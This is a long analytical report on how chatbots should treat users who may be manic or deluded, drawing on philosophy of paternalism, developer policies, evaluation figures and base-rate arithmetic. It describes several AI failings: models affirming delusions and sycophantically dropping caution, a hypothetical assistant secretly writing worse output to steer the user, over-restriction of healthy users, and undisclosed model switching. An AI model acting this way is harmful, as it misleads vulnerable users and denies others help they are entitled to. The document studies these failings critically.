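The people in these examples mostly face force or treatment they don't want. An assistant that won't write the next page imposes neither. One could argue that it doesn't interfere at all, because nobody is owed another's participation. Mill listed avoidance among the ways people may respond to conduct they dislike. Feinberg's treatment of consent also supports this argument. A person's consent to a risk can remove the objection to helping them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help.

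Mill, though, was thinking of people who keep away for their own benefit, whereas the assistant would be refusing for the user's benefit. Den Hartogh describes the typical case of paternalism as acting against someone's wishes to protect their well-being, which doesn't require force. Refusing to write the page because the user needs sleep is therefore paternalistic, even if the user had no right to the page. It would not be paternalistic to refuse because the page would present a false result as true, and the same reason would apply to a mistake in the researcher's paper.

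The assistant's power over the user also matters. Someone who has done all their work with one assistant, and has nobody else to ask at four in the morning, can't dismiss its refusal as easily as a stranger's. The company behind it sets one policy for millions of people, and if its competitors adopt similar policies, those people have nowhere else to go. Feinberg counts some measures that merely withhold something, such as denying an application, among the ways a state can interfere with people's liberty. An assistant's refusal becomes more like one of these as users have fewer alternatives. For now there are many chatbots and they behave very differently, so one refusal is a fairly mild interference for most users, but a more serious one for those who depend on a single product.

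An assistant may give shorter answers or leave out part of the work if it says so, but it may not secretly give worse answers while pretending to do its best. Suppose it agrees to continue but deliberately writes something dull and shallow, hoping that the manic user will get bored and go to bed. Unlike with a refusal, which might look harsher, the user can't object, explain themselves or try a different product, because they don't know that anything has changed. Soft paternalists want to protect choices from ignorance, and here the assistant would be causing the ignorance. If it has misjudged the tired researcher, they could submit a paper that relies on a calculation it botched on purpose.

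### A friend, a bartender and a doctor

A friend who has been listening to the theory all week can say, "I'm going to bed, let's talk tomorrow." Nobody would call this oppression. The friend is free to leave, has probably known the person for years, and will be there tomorrow to see how they are. An assistant is just as free to disagree, but it can't truthfully claim to be tired. A good friend wouldn't praise the theory for five days and then go silent without explanation.

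A bartender's position is closer to the assistant's in some ways. The bar sells the thing that impairs the customer's judgement, and it earns more if the customer keeps drinking. In many places the law forbids serving people who are obviously drunk. A bartender can refuse the next whisky without diagnosing alcoholism, and can still offer water, conversation or a taxi. The assistant could likewise stop praising a manic user's theory and adding to it, while still talking about the user's day. But drunkenness is fairly easy to see and usually wears off by morning. Mania lasts longer and is harder to recognise, especially from text alone. An assistant that held back whenever a user's writing seemed manic would do so with many users who were well.

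A doctor can refuse to prescribe a harmful drug even if the patient is competent and begs for it. Feinberg describes three versions of Mr Roe, a patient who wants such a drug. In the first, he wrongly insists that the drug is harmless. In the second, he wants to be harmed, which is strange enough to justify checking whether he is ill. In the third, he accepts the harm because he expects so much pleasure, and Feinberg calls this case the litmus test for distinguishing liberals from paternalists. A manic user who says "my brain has stopped needing sleep" is like the first Mr Roe, while one who says "I'll feel awful tomorrow and it's worth it" is like the third.

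A doctor's refusal has more effect than an assistant's, because the patient often can't get the drug without a prescription. The doctor also has expert knowledge and a duty of care, so refusing one drug doesn't end the responsibility to the patient. An assistant lacks most of that authority, and it would be odd for it to claim the doctor's right to refuse without accepting any of the duty to stay with the patient. In all three cases, the person may decline to do one thing, says so openly, and doesn't abandon the other person. The analogies give much more support to an assistant that stops building on the user's theory but keeps talking than to one that ends the chat.

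### Being disbelieved because one seems ill

Overruling someone usually begins with not believing them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for the wrong done to a speaker when prejudice leads a listener to give their word less credit than it deserves. People with psychiatric diagnoses are clearly at risk of this. Suppose the tired researcher mentioned on Tuesday that they have bipolar disorder and have been well for six years. If they say on Friday that they are exhausted but fine, and the assistant discounts this because of the diagnosis, it wrongs them even if it stays polite. It also teaches them not to mention the diagnosis again, which will make it harder for the assistant to judge how they are next time.

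Disbelief isn't always unjust, because the diagnosis does make an episode more likely, and an assistant that ignored everything it knew about a user would be no fairer. Disbelief is unjust when the assistant lets the diagnosis outweigh better evidence, such as the researcher's own clear account of how tired they are and what they plan to do about it. Feinberg warns that a very strange choice may be a reason to suspect illness but can't be the only evidence of it, which is much like the warning about circular tests of insight.

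The assistant should also consider the user's claims about the world separately from their claims about themselves. A manic person can be right that an equation is wrong, a manager is hostile or a drug has side effects. The assistant should check the equation as it would for anyone else, and say so if the user is right. Taking people seriously doesn't mean agreeing with them. ChatGPT's constant agreement did not help Allan Brooks, who kept asking whether he was wrong.

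### The company's own interests

Unlike most friends, the company that runs an assistant may gain a good deal from longer conversations. Brooks bought a subscription in his first week. A company that earns more from heavier use has a reason to let the manic user continue, and can describe this as respect for their autonomy.

Mill called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting excessive drinking "a real evil" that justified the state in "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees". But he opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because this inconvenienced everyone when only a few drank too much, and treated working people like children. Applied to chatbots, his view would allow strict rules against flattering users to keep them talking, but not a general curfew, which would also restrict a researcher who was merely tired.

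Legal liability gives companies the opposite incentive. Brooks sued OpenAI over what its chatbot had encouraged him to believe, but someone whom an assistant needlessly tells to get some sleep is unlikely to sue. A cautious company may therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. The two incentives don't reliably cancel out. They could produce an assistant that gives a helpline number to protect the company and then writes the next page to keep the customer, which would serve neither the user's safety nor their autonomy.

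Mixed motives don't prove that a policy is wrong. Feinberg observed that a good reason can justify a law even if it played no part in why legislators passed it, and the same is true of a company's rules. He also suggested that we can recognize a false protective purpose by comparing the harm a rule prevents with the harm it inflicts. Smoking one marijuana cigarette once carried a penalty of up to thirty years in prison, which concern for the smoker's health could hardly explain. Similarly, if a company closed the manic user's account and deleted a week of their work because they might be ill, it would be hard to believe the company had acted for their sake.

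## What do developers tell their assistants to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish the instructions they give their models. Both companies tell their assistants not to go along with a user's delusion, even if the user asks them to, and both warn against paternalism. When an assistant is unsure about the user, the companies mostly let it judge which concern matters more.

### OpenAI's rule, and who can switch it off

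In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to "attempt to recognize potential signs of delusions or mania and respond safely and empathetically". It also tells them to accept the user's feelings without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. An assistant could therefore tell the manic user that their excitement is understandable, but not that the discovery is real.

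How binding this is depends on where the rule sits in a ranking of five levels. Higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | A company that builds an app on the model | Give medical information without definitive medical advice |
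| User | The user, by saying so | Be supportive in mental health discussions, and never change or quit the conversation |
| Guideline | The user, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. The rule on delusion and mania is a deliberate exception. A user can't switch it off by saying "keep going", and neither can a company that sells a companion app built on an OpenAI model.

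"Don't tell me to rest" is an ordinary user instruction. It can override the gentle encouragement to seek support, which is only a user-level default, so an assistant that follows the rules should stop telling the tired researcher to go to bed. But it can't override the root rule, so the same instruction restricts the assistant less when it comes from the manic user, though only if the model has detected the mania.

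OpenAI doesn't say how sure the model has to be. "Potential signs" is a low threshold, and sleeping three hours a night for a week might meet it. The example of the Iceland traveller doesn't help much, because everything in that message points to the same conclusion. A tired, excited user who may be right about their result is much harder to judge.

Three other passages affect the manic user's chat. A model must not let its own earlier messages change how it reads a higher-level rule, so having praised the theory on Monday is no reason to keep praising it on Friday. If a rule materially changes the answer, the model must not apply it quietly in a way that misleads the user, so it can't secretly make the page of theory dull on purpose. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so if the user had asked on Monday to be told when to sleep, saying "don't" on Friday would cancel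 that request.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI added the rule on delusion and mania in October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe the rule as an extension of the section on self-harm. In August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could help in the manic user's case, since an assistant can question a premise in a proof without forming a view about who wrote it.

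In a larger revision on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the new passage on paternalism, in which OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. The model should consider how the user might react to information they have overlooked, or to a chance to think again. If they are about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret sending it. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would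 eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

This directly answers Feinberg's idea of carrying out a person's real choice. An assistant may tell the manic user that they will probably see things differently after a night's sleep, but it may not stop work as though they had already agreed. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

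That seems to conflict with the reply to the Iceland traveller, who got a warning but no flights. OpenAI's release note for the revision lists no change to the rule on delusion and mania, so the rule presumably still stands as an exception to the general principle. If so, the model should warn and then comply unless the user appears manic, in which case the recommended behaviour may be to withhold the help.

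Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be a user who might be manic and wants help sending a resignation letter.

Another change is relevant to that letter. In September 2025, OpenAI told models that can take actions, such as sending emails, to prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. Mowshowitz notes that the section on side effects has since moved from root to user level, so users can explicitly waive it. This may make little practical difference, because users could already authorize such actions, but a manic user is likely to waive a safeguard against irreversible steps.

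### How well ChatGPT follows the rule

A published rule describes what a company is aiming for. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the *Model Spec* "a north star", and the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* says that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the desirable and undesirable replies to them. In a sample from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model answers that "no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts". It then offers breathing exercises, suggests talking to a professional or a friend, and asks what feels most frightening. This is much blunter than the question about the newscasters, and the conversation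 continues. But this user had begged for help, and the manic user hasn't.

OpenAI reported three results for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms after it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model:

| Measure | Older model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rated replies in challenging conversations (n=677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 challenging conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 version | Compliant replies rose from 27% to 92% |
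| Estimate from real ChatGPT use | GPT-5, August 2025 version | 65% fewer replies that fell short |

The experts' figure is relative to GPT-4o. If they had disliked 50 of every 100 GPT-4o replies, they would still have disliked about 30 of every 100 from the new model. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so neither of the first two rows shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

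The automated result looks far better, with failures dropping from 73 percent to 8 percent, but we can't compare the two tests directly because they used different older models. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may do better on the automated test than with clinicians who use their own judgment. The clinicians themselves didn't always agree on what a good reply was.

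Even perfect compliance would show only that the replies matched what OpenAI wanted, not that users were better off. The figures don't measure whether anyone slept, saw a doctor or took the theory to another chatbot. They also don't measure how often the updated model treats a healthy person as ill. An assistant that told everybody to rest might score fairly well on a test made up entirely of worrying conversations.

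The same announcement also gives no result for long conversations involving psychosis or mania, though it reports that the latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was working on tests that simulate extended mental health conversations. These should be more informative than tests with a handful of messages, since Allan Brooks's chat lasted three weeks.

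### Notes that carry over between chats

A model can also miss a pattern when the signs are spread over several chats. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI described a partial remedy. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory it uses to personalize replies.

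In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a note can make the model cautious in another chat, where the user can't see the reason. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

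The safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion or mania. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber safety as possible extensions. So if the manic user opens a new chat on Friday, ordinary memory may carry over the theory, but there will be no safety summary showing that the user has slept little all week.

Extending the notes to mania would help with this, but it would create a new risk of biasing how the next model interprets everything the tired researcher writes. Unlike a note that a user "said they had planned a suicide", which records an event, a note that they "may be manic" records a guess. Recording hours slept and decisions planned, without a label, would be safer.

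### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic gives Claude its general values in a constitution, published in January 2026. It gives more specific instructions in system prompts, which Claude receives at the start of each chat in Anthropic's own apps. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity would endanger only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing and avoid encouraging them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic describes flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful.

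Asking what someone would endorse on reflection works well for the tired researcher, who will probably be glad of the help next week, but badly for the manic user. Mania impairs their present reflection, and Claude can only guess what they will think once they recover. OpenAI, in its 2026 passage, tells models not to treat such a guess as a decision. Anthropic gives these guesses a larger role, though its constitution applies them to reliance on Claude rather than to every request.

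Anthropic also suggests that, for doubtful requests, Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. This exercise suits the two users because they write nearly the same thing. But the answer depends on how many of the people writing "keep going" are ill, and Claude has no obvious way of knowing that.

Since the summer of 2025, Claude's system prompts have included an instruction for when it notices signs that someone may *unknowingly* be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality. Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs, share its concerns openly, and perhaps suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. The 2025 wording adds that it should neither sugar-coat its concerns nor infantilize the user. The word "unknowingly" makes this an instruction about lack of insight,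 which OpenAI's rule doesn't mention.

The companies also differ over how much their assistants should say. OpenAI tells its models to avoid giving diagnoses, while Anthropic tells Claude to say openly that it is worried. A sentence like "You've slept three hours a night for a week and you've become certain very quickly, and that worries me" would satisfy both. "You are manic" would break OpenAI's rule, and Claude could not know that it was true.

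Neither company settles whether the assistant should write the next page. Checking one of the manic user's equations might reinforce the belief or expose the error. In later system prompts, Anthropic protects the researcher in one respect by telling Claude that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not a sign of detachment from reality.

Some Claude models can end a chat. Anthropic introduced the feature for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, citing the possible welfare of the model. It was meant for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after attempts to redirect the user had failed, or for users who asked Claude to end the chat. Anthropic told Claude not to use it when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. A user whose chat ends can start another immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The manic user is polite, excited and possibly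 at risk, so Claude should not end the chat.

### Reminders in long Claude conversations

In 2025 Anthropic began adding a "long conversation reminder" to the end of users' messages once a chat became long. It repeated some of Claude's instructions, including to avoid flattery, give honest feedback and watch for signs of mania or psychosis.

Developers have a good technical reason to repeat these instructions. In a small experiment for *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models partway through a simulated chat to be honest. The models pushed back against the user's delusional claims, then drifted back to affirming them within a few turns. They correctly criticized the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drift. Luthra suspects, but did not test, that a brief correction can't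 outweigh all the model's earlier agreement. Most of the experiments used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, so other models may take longer to drift back.

Users who had spent hours working with Claude on a novel, a philosophical argument or a piece of software complained that the reminders abruptly turned a warm collaborator cold and made it question their mental health. Complaints on forums can't show how common this was, but the design made it likely. The length of the chat triggered the reminders, and a tired researcher can have as long a chat as a manic user. A model that has just been instructed to look for mania is also more likely to find signs of it.

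Anthropic kept the reminder but changed the instructions around it. By late 2025, it was telling Claude in system prompts that the reminder came from Anthropic, and that Claude should follow it where relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The sentence about reasonable disagreement appeared in the same period. These changes should reduce false alarms, though they again rely on Claude to recognize which long chats are worrying.

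### Being moved to another model

OpenAI handled the problem partly by changing which model replied. In September 2025 it began sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. From 3 October it used an updated GPT-5 Instant for these, which it said did equally well and replied faster.

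Many of the users who objected had chosen GPT-4o, and some were paying for access to it. They said that ordinary sadness or affection could trigger a switch, that the new model's tone disrupted the conversation, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. They also resented finding out about the switches by accident. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active only if they asked.

The switch doesn't in itself override the user, because the conversation can continue on the same subject. It may even help, since GPT-4o readily went along with Lee's delusions in the tests. The secrecy is harder to defend, for the same reason as with the deliberately dull page. A suspicious user who discovers the switch may also decide that the company is interfering with their chatbot, a fear that appears in Moore and colleagues' chat logs. A short notice would fix most of this, but the user would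 then learn that something they wrote had raised concern.

In October 2025 Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company would relax the restrictions in most cases. The dispute over GPT-4o ended differently, with OpenAI removing the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

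### Google and independent tests

Google publishes much less about how Gemini should behave. As of 2025, its policy guidelines for the Gemini app ruled out instructions for suicide and self-harm but had no specific rule on delusions or mania, so outsiders have to judge Gemini mainly by its replies.

In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published the largest independent test so far of how chatbots respond to users in crisis. The lab simulated more than 50,000 conversations between suicidal, psychotic or manic users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, and scored the models on 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how real people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic.

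Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, which suggests that OpenAI's reported improvement isn't just a product of its own marking scheme. The newer models still sometimes struggled with less clear situations, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide. A cheerful user asking for the next page of a physics proof is also a less clear case.

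## How often would an assistant misjudge a user?

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on the model to detect when a user may be manic or psychotic. OpenAI's published test results don't show how often this leads to false alarms and misses in ordinary use, but we can estimate this roughly. Because people in an episode are a tiny minority of users, false alarms are hard to avoid even with a very accurate model.

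### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to 700 people in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of them and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else. Both percentages are illustrative and don't describe any real product. For every million users in a week:

1. The detector catches 630 of the 700 and misses the other 70.
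2. It wrongly flags 1 percent of the remaining 999,300 users, which makes 9,993 false alarms.
3. It flags 10,623 people in total, and only 630 of them, or 5.9 percent, really show the signs.

This detector classifies 99 percent of users correctly, but 94 percent of the people it flags are healthy, because healthy users are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

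The same sum works for any detector. If *p* is the share of users who are ill, *s* the share of ill users the detector catches, and *f* the share of well users it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is this small, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on *f* than on *s*. Catching all 700 people would raise that share only from 5.9 to 6.5 percent, but clearing 99.9 percent of well users instead of 99 percent would raise it to 38.7 percent.

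OpenAI describes this problem in a footnote to its estimate: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the system finds. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A developer can adjust how easily a detector raises an alarm, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other. The first three rows below could be one detector at three settings, and the last row is a better detector. All the numbers are illustrative and are per million users.

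| Detector | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, clears 95% | 693 | 7 | 49,965 | 1.4% |
| Catches 90%, clears 99% | 630 | 70 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| Catches 50%, clears 99.99% | 350 | 350 | 100 | 77.8% |
| Catches 90%, clears 99.9% | 630 | 70 | 999 | 38.7% |

The results get worse if the model judges one message at a time, because OpenAI found possible signs in only 0.01 percent of messages. If a detector caught 90 percent of those messages and cleared 99 percent of the rest, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

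Healthy people also face the test again every week. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, someone who used ChatGPT weekly for a year would have a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In practice, the assistant would probably misjudge the same few people repeatedly, such as novelists and researchers who work at night, and most users would never notice a problem.

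An assistant can also consider what a user tells it, not just how common mania is among people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Suppose that of 1,000 people who have slept three hours a night for a week and write "keep going", 100 are manic. A detector that catches 90 percent of manic people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 90 of the 100 who are manic and 9 of the 900 who are not, so about 91 percent of its flags would be right.

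But the detector is unlikely to do so well with this group. The healthy people it mistakes for manic ones are mostly like the tired researcher, as is everyone here. If it cleared only 80 percent of the healthy people, it would raise 180 false alarms, and two thirds of its flags would be wrong. No one knows whether the true share of manic people in this group is one in ten, one in a hundred or one in two.

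### How many users are in an episode?

OpenAI calls its 0.07 percent figure an initial estimate and warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of well people would produce a higher figure than OpenAI's even if no user was ill. OpenAI must therefore have used a stricter measure, which usually misses more people who are ill, or corrected for false alarms.

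One objection to OpenAI's estimate is that it is far below the rate of illness in the general population. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* cites research finding that about 3 percent of people worldwide have a psychotic disorder and that 6 percent have a psychotic experience at some point in their lives. The first figure is more than forty times OpenAI's.

Many people with a psychotic disorder are well in any given week, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But if only one in ten of them had symptoms that week, the rate would be 0.3 percent, four times OpenAI's estimate, even without counting mania without psychosis. OpenAI's system may miss many people, or people in an episode may use ChatGPT less than others do or write messages that give no sign of it, as the Vanderbilt patients who asked for recipes did.

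Suppose the true rate is 0.7 percent, or 7,000 people per million. If the detector still caught 90 percent of them and cleared 99 percent of the rest, 39 percent of its flags would be correct, up from 5.9 percent. But if only 700 of the 7,000 showed any signs in their messages, the detector would catch 630 and miss 6,370, or 91 percent of those who were ill. Many of these misses would do no harm, because a chat about recipes doesn't feed a delusion. The harm would come from missing people like the manic user, whose messages feed the episode but look like physics.

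### A similar number from Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076 percent of them. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* calls this rate comparable to the earlier one, but warns that the definitions are broad and the detection methods differ.

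The two figures are close largely by coincidence, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and rated what Claude did in them, such as confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Their count would leave out a deluded user whom Claude answered well, but it might include a healthy user who received invented facts.

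Their measure of vulnerability is closer to a measure of the user's own state. Its most serious level, which they describe as "severely compromised capacity", appeared in about one conversation in 300, more than four times as often as severe reality distortion. But that level covers any acute crisis or immediate danger, including suicidal thoughts and domestic abuse, so it isn't an estimate of psychosis or mania either.

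This study also shows how hard it is to build a good classifier. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, but it also removed about one in ten of those with a moderate or severe problem before they reached the main classifier. A chat about a new theory of physics could easily look technical enough to be screened out.

On a test set, more than 95 percent of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every severe case as moderate would still be within one level on all of those cases.

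The classifier also made some odd mistakes when searching for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. It flagged some conversations because they contained the word "master", even though the users had told Claude to call *them* "Master" or the phrase "Problem solved, my master" appeared only in computer code.

### What misleads a model

Many misjudgements happen because the assistant lacks facts from outside the chat. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives the example of a person who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Most people who say this mean it literally, and a sensible reply would suggest calling the police or going into hiding. For someone with paranoid schizophrenia, the same reply could strengthen a delusion. The model can't tell the two cases apart from the message alone, because it has no access to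 the person's history, usual state of mind or facial expression.

Garcia and colleagues expect models to miss symptoms by answering every user as if they were typical. A model can also make the opposite error, treating a message about a cartel's threats as a symptom when the threats are real, which would leave the user in danger.

In a single role-play, an assistant can mistake a character's distress for the user's and also miss distress the user really feels. Sharma and colleagues describe long role-plays in which characters were suicidal, panicked or abused. The users stayed in control of the story and sometimes pointed out that it was fiction, but the researchers still could not tell how much of the distress was personal. Two users briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to deal with trauma. An assistant that assumed all the distress was fictional would have missed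 those two people, though it would be useless to novelists if it treated every despairing character as a patient.

Religious beliefs are hard to judge because the definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that a person's culture or religion explains. In one group of conversations in the Claude study, users said they were prophets, shamans, divine beings or God, and Claude confirmed these claims with phrases like "YOU ARE" and "THIS IS REAL". It shouldn't have, but the users may have differed a great deal. In some churches, a member who speaks of a prophetic calling is saying something fairly ordinary, and the congregation would know whether this person had changed recently. An assistant would have to guess what the congregation thinks.

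Writing style is also a poor guide. Long unpunctuated messages, capital letters and sudden changes of subject may come from racing thoughts, but also from writing in a second language, dictation software or long-standing habit. Someone who is deluded may write tidy prose, as in the cases that Morrin and colleagues collected. A change in style would be better evidence, but an assistant can detect one only if it has messages from when the person was well.

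Sycophancy mostly causes misses. In some medical conversations in the Claude study, Claude began cautiously but dropped its caution after the user objected. A user who says "Don't tell me to rest" could have the same effect on a model that had correctly detected a problem. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* compares this to a known attack on a model's safeguards, in which the attacker starts with harmless requests and goes a little further each time, building on the model's earlier answers. A deluded user does something similar without meaning to, although the safer models in that study became more careful as the conversation went on.

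Users rarely correct this kind of miss. Sharma and colleagues found that in the distorted conversations, people seldom tested their beliefs against reality, and most built on what Claude had confirmed. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The manic user would probably give a thumbs-up too, while the tired researcher would be annoyed by a false alarm and might complain. A company that relied only on user feedback would therefore hear far more about false alarms than about misses.

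Sycophancy could also produce a false alarm. An anxious but healthy person who keeps asking whether they are becoming manic might eventually get a yes from a model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Claims that are true but unlikely deserve separate treatment, because in November 2026 one of the best-known warning signs became less reliable.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the December 2025 conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a group of users who had become convinced, over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, that they had solved this or another great problem. Claude told them things like "you've solved it" and rarely questioned the claim. It was reasonable at the time to see such a claim as a sign of possible delusion. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs every year and almost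 all are wrong.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct.

A detector trained on the earlier cases would have flagged the letter in which Alpöge announced his result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as writing that "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line". He also called what he had seen "one dawn across science of something far greater". Alpöge is a mathematician and he was right, but his letter has the same features that make the manic user's messages look worrying, namely a world-changing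 discovery, great excitement and an AI described as a brilliant partner.

Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked Claude for the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and said that any answer above 0.5 percent would be badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest mistake in the forecast was not considering why anyone would ask. The question was itself some evidence that a proof might already exist. An assistant could make the same mistake with a user by estimating how unlikely a claim is in general and ignoring what this particular person might know.

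The proof has different implications for three things a user might now write:

- "Someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis with an AI." This is true. A model whose training ended before November 2026 might still deny it, unless it searches the web, and could even take it as a sign of illness.
- "I have proved the Riemann hypothesis with an AI." People can still find new proofs of a known result, but without further evidence this is still probably wrong.
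- "I have solved another famous problem with an AI." This is also probably wrong, but a model can no longer dismiss it because nobody has ever done such a thing.

A detector with a fixed list of impossible achievements would soon be out of date. P versus NP, for example, is a central open problem in computer science. According to Mowshowitz, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week, though he thought this was an overreaction.

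Even a wrong proof is weak evidence of illness, because healthy people often make mistakes in mathematics. How someone treats the possibility of error is still the better sign. Mowshowitz also mentions Alessandro Maria Masullo, who is working on a different possible proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a 940-page manuscript. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. An assistant that considered only the size of the claim would overlook that he acknowledges its flaws.

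A mathematical claim can often be checked without judging the person who makes it. Dozens of people in the Lean and Mathlib communities compiled Alpöge's code, and several independent programs checked the proof. The communities also used two tools to confirm that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some other statement. That last step matters for users like Brooks, whose chatbot wrote programs that ran but did not do what it said they did. A theory of physics is harder to check, since no program can confirm that a set of equations describes the world. The assistant can still look for errors in the algebra, but a theory with correct algebra may be false, and a user may make algebraic errors just because they are tired.

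### How models compare with clinicians

Several studies from 2026 compare models with professionals on related judgements. None of them measures whether a chat user can make a particular decision, such as whether to keep working tonight.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how often an assistant would misjudge a user's symptoms. One trained actor played three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, in interviews of about half an hour each. Ten models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the videos. Both groups judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess, and the researchers compared their answers with those of three senior psychiatrists.

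| Patient | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' average | Clinicians' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% | 36–89% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% | 37–83% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% | 36–79% |

GPT-5.1 did about as well as the average clinician, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for this comparison because it had done best, which biases the result upward. In the same test conditions, the ten models averaged 65 percent for mania.

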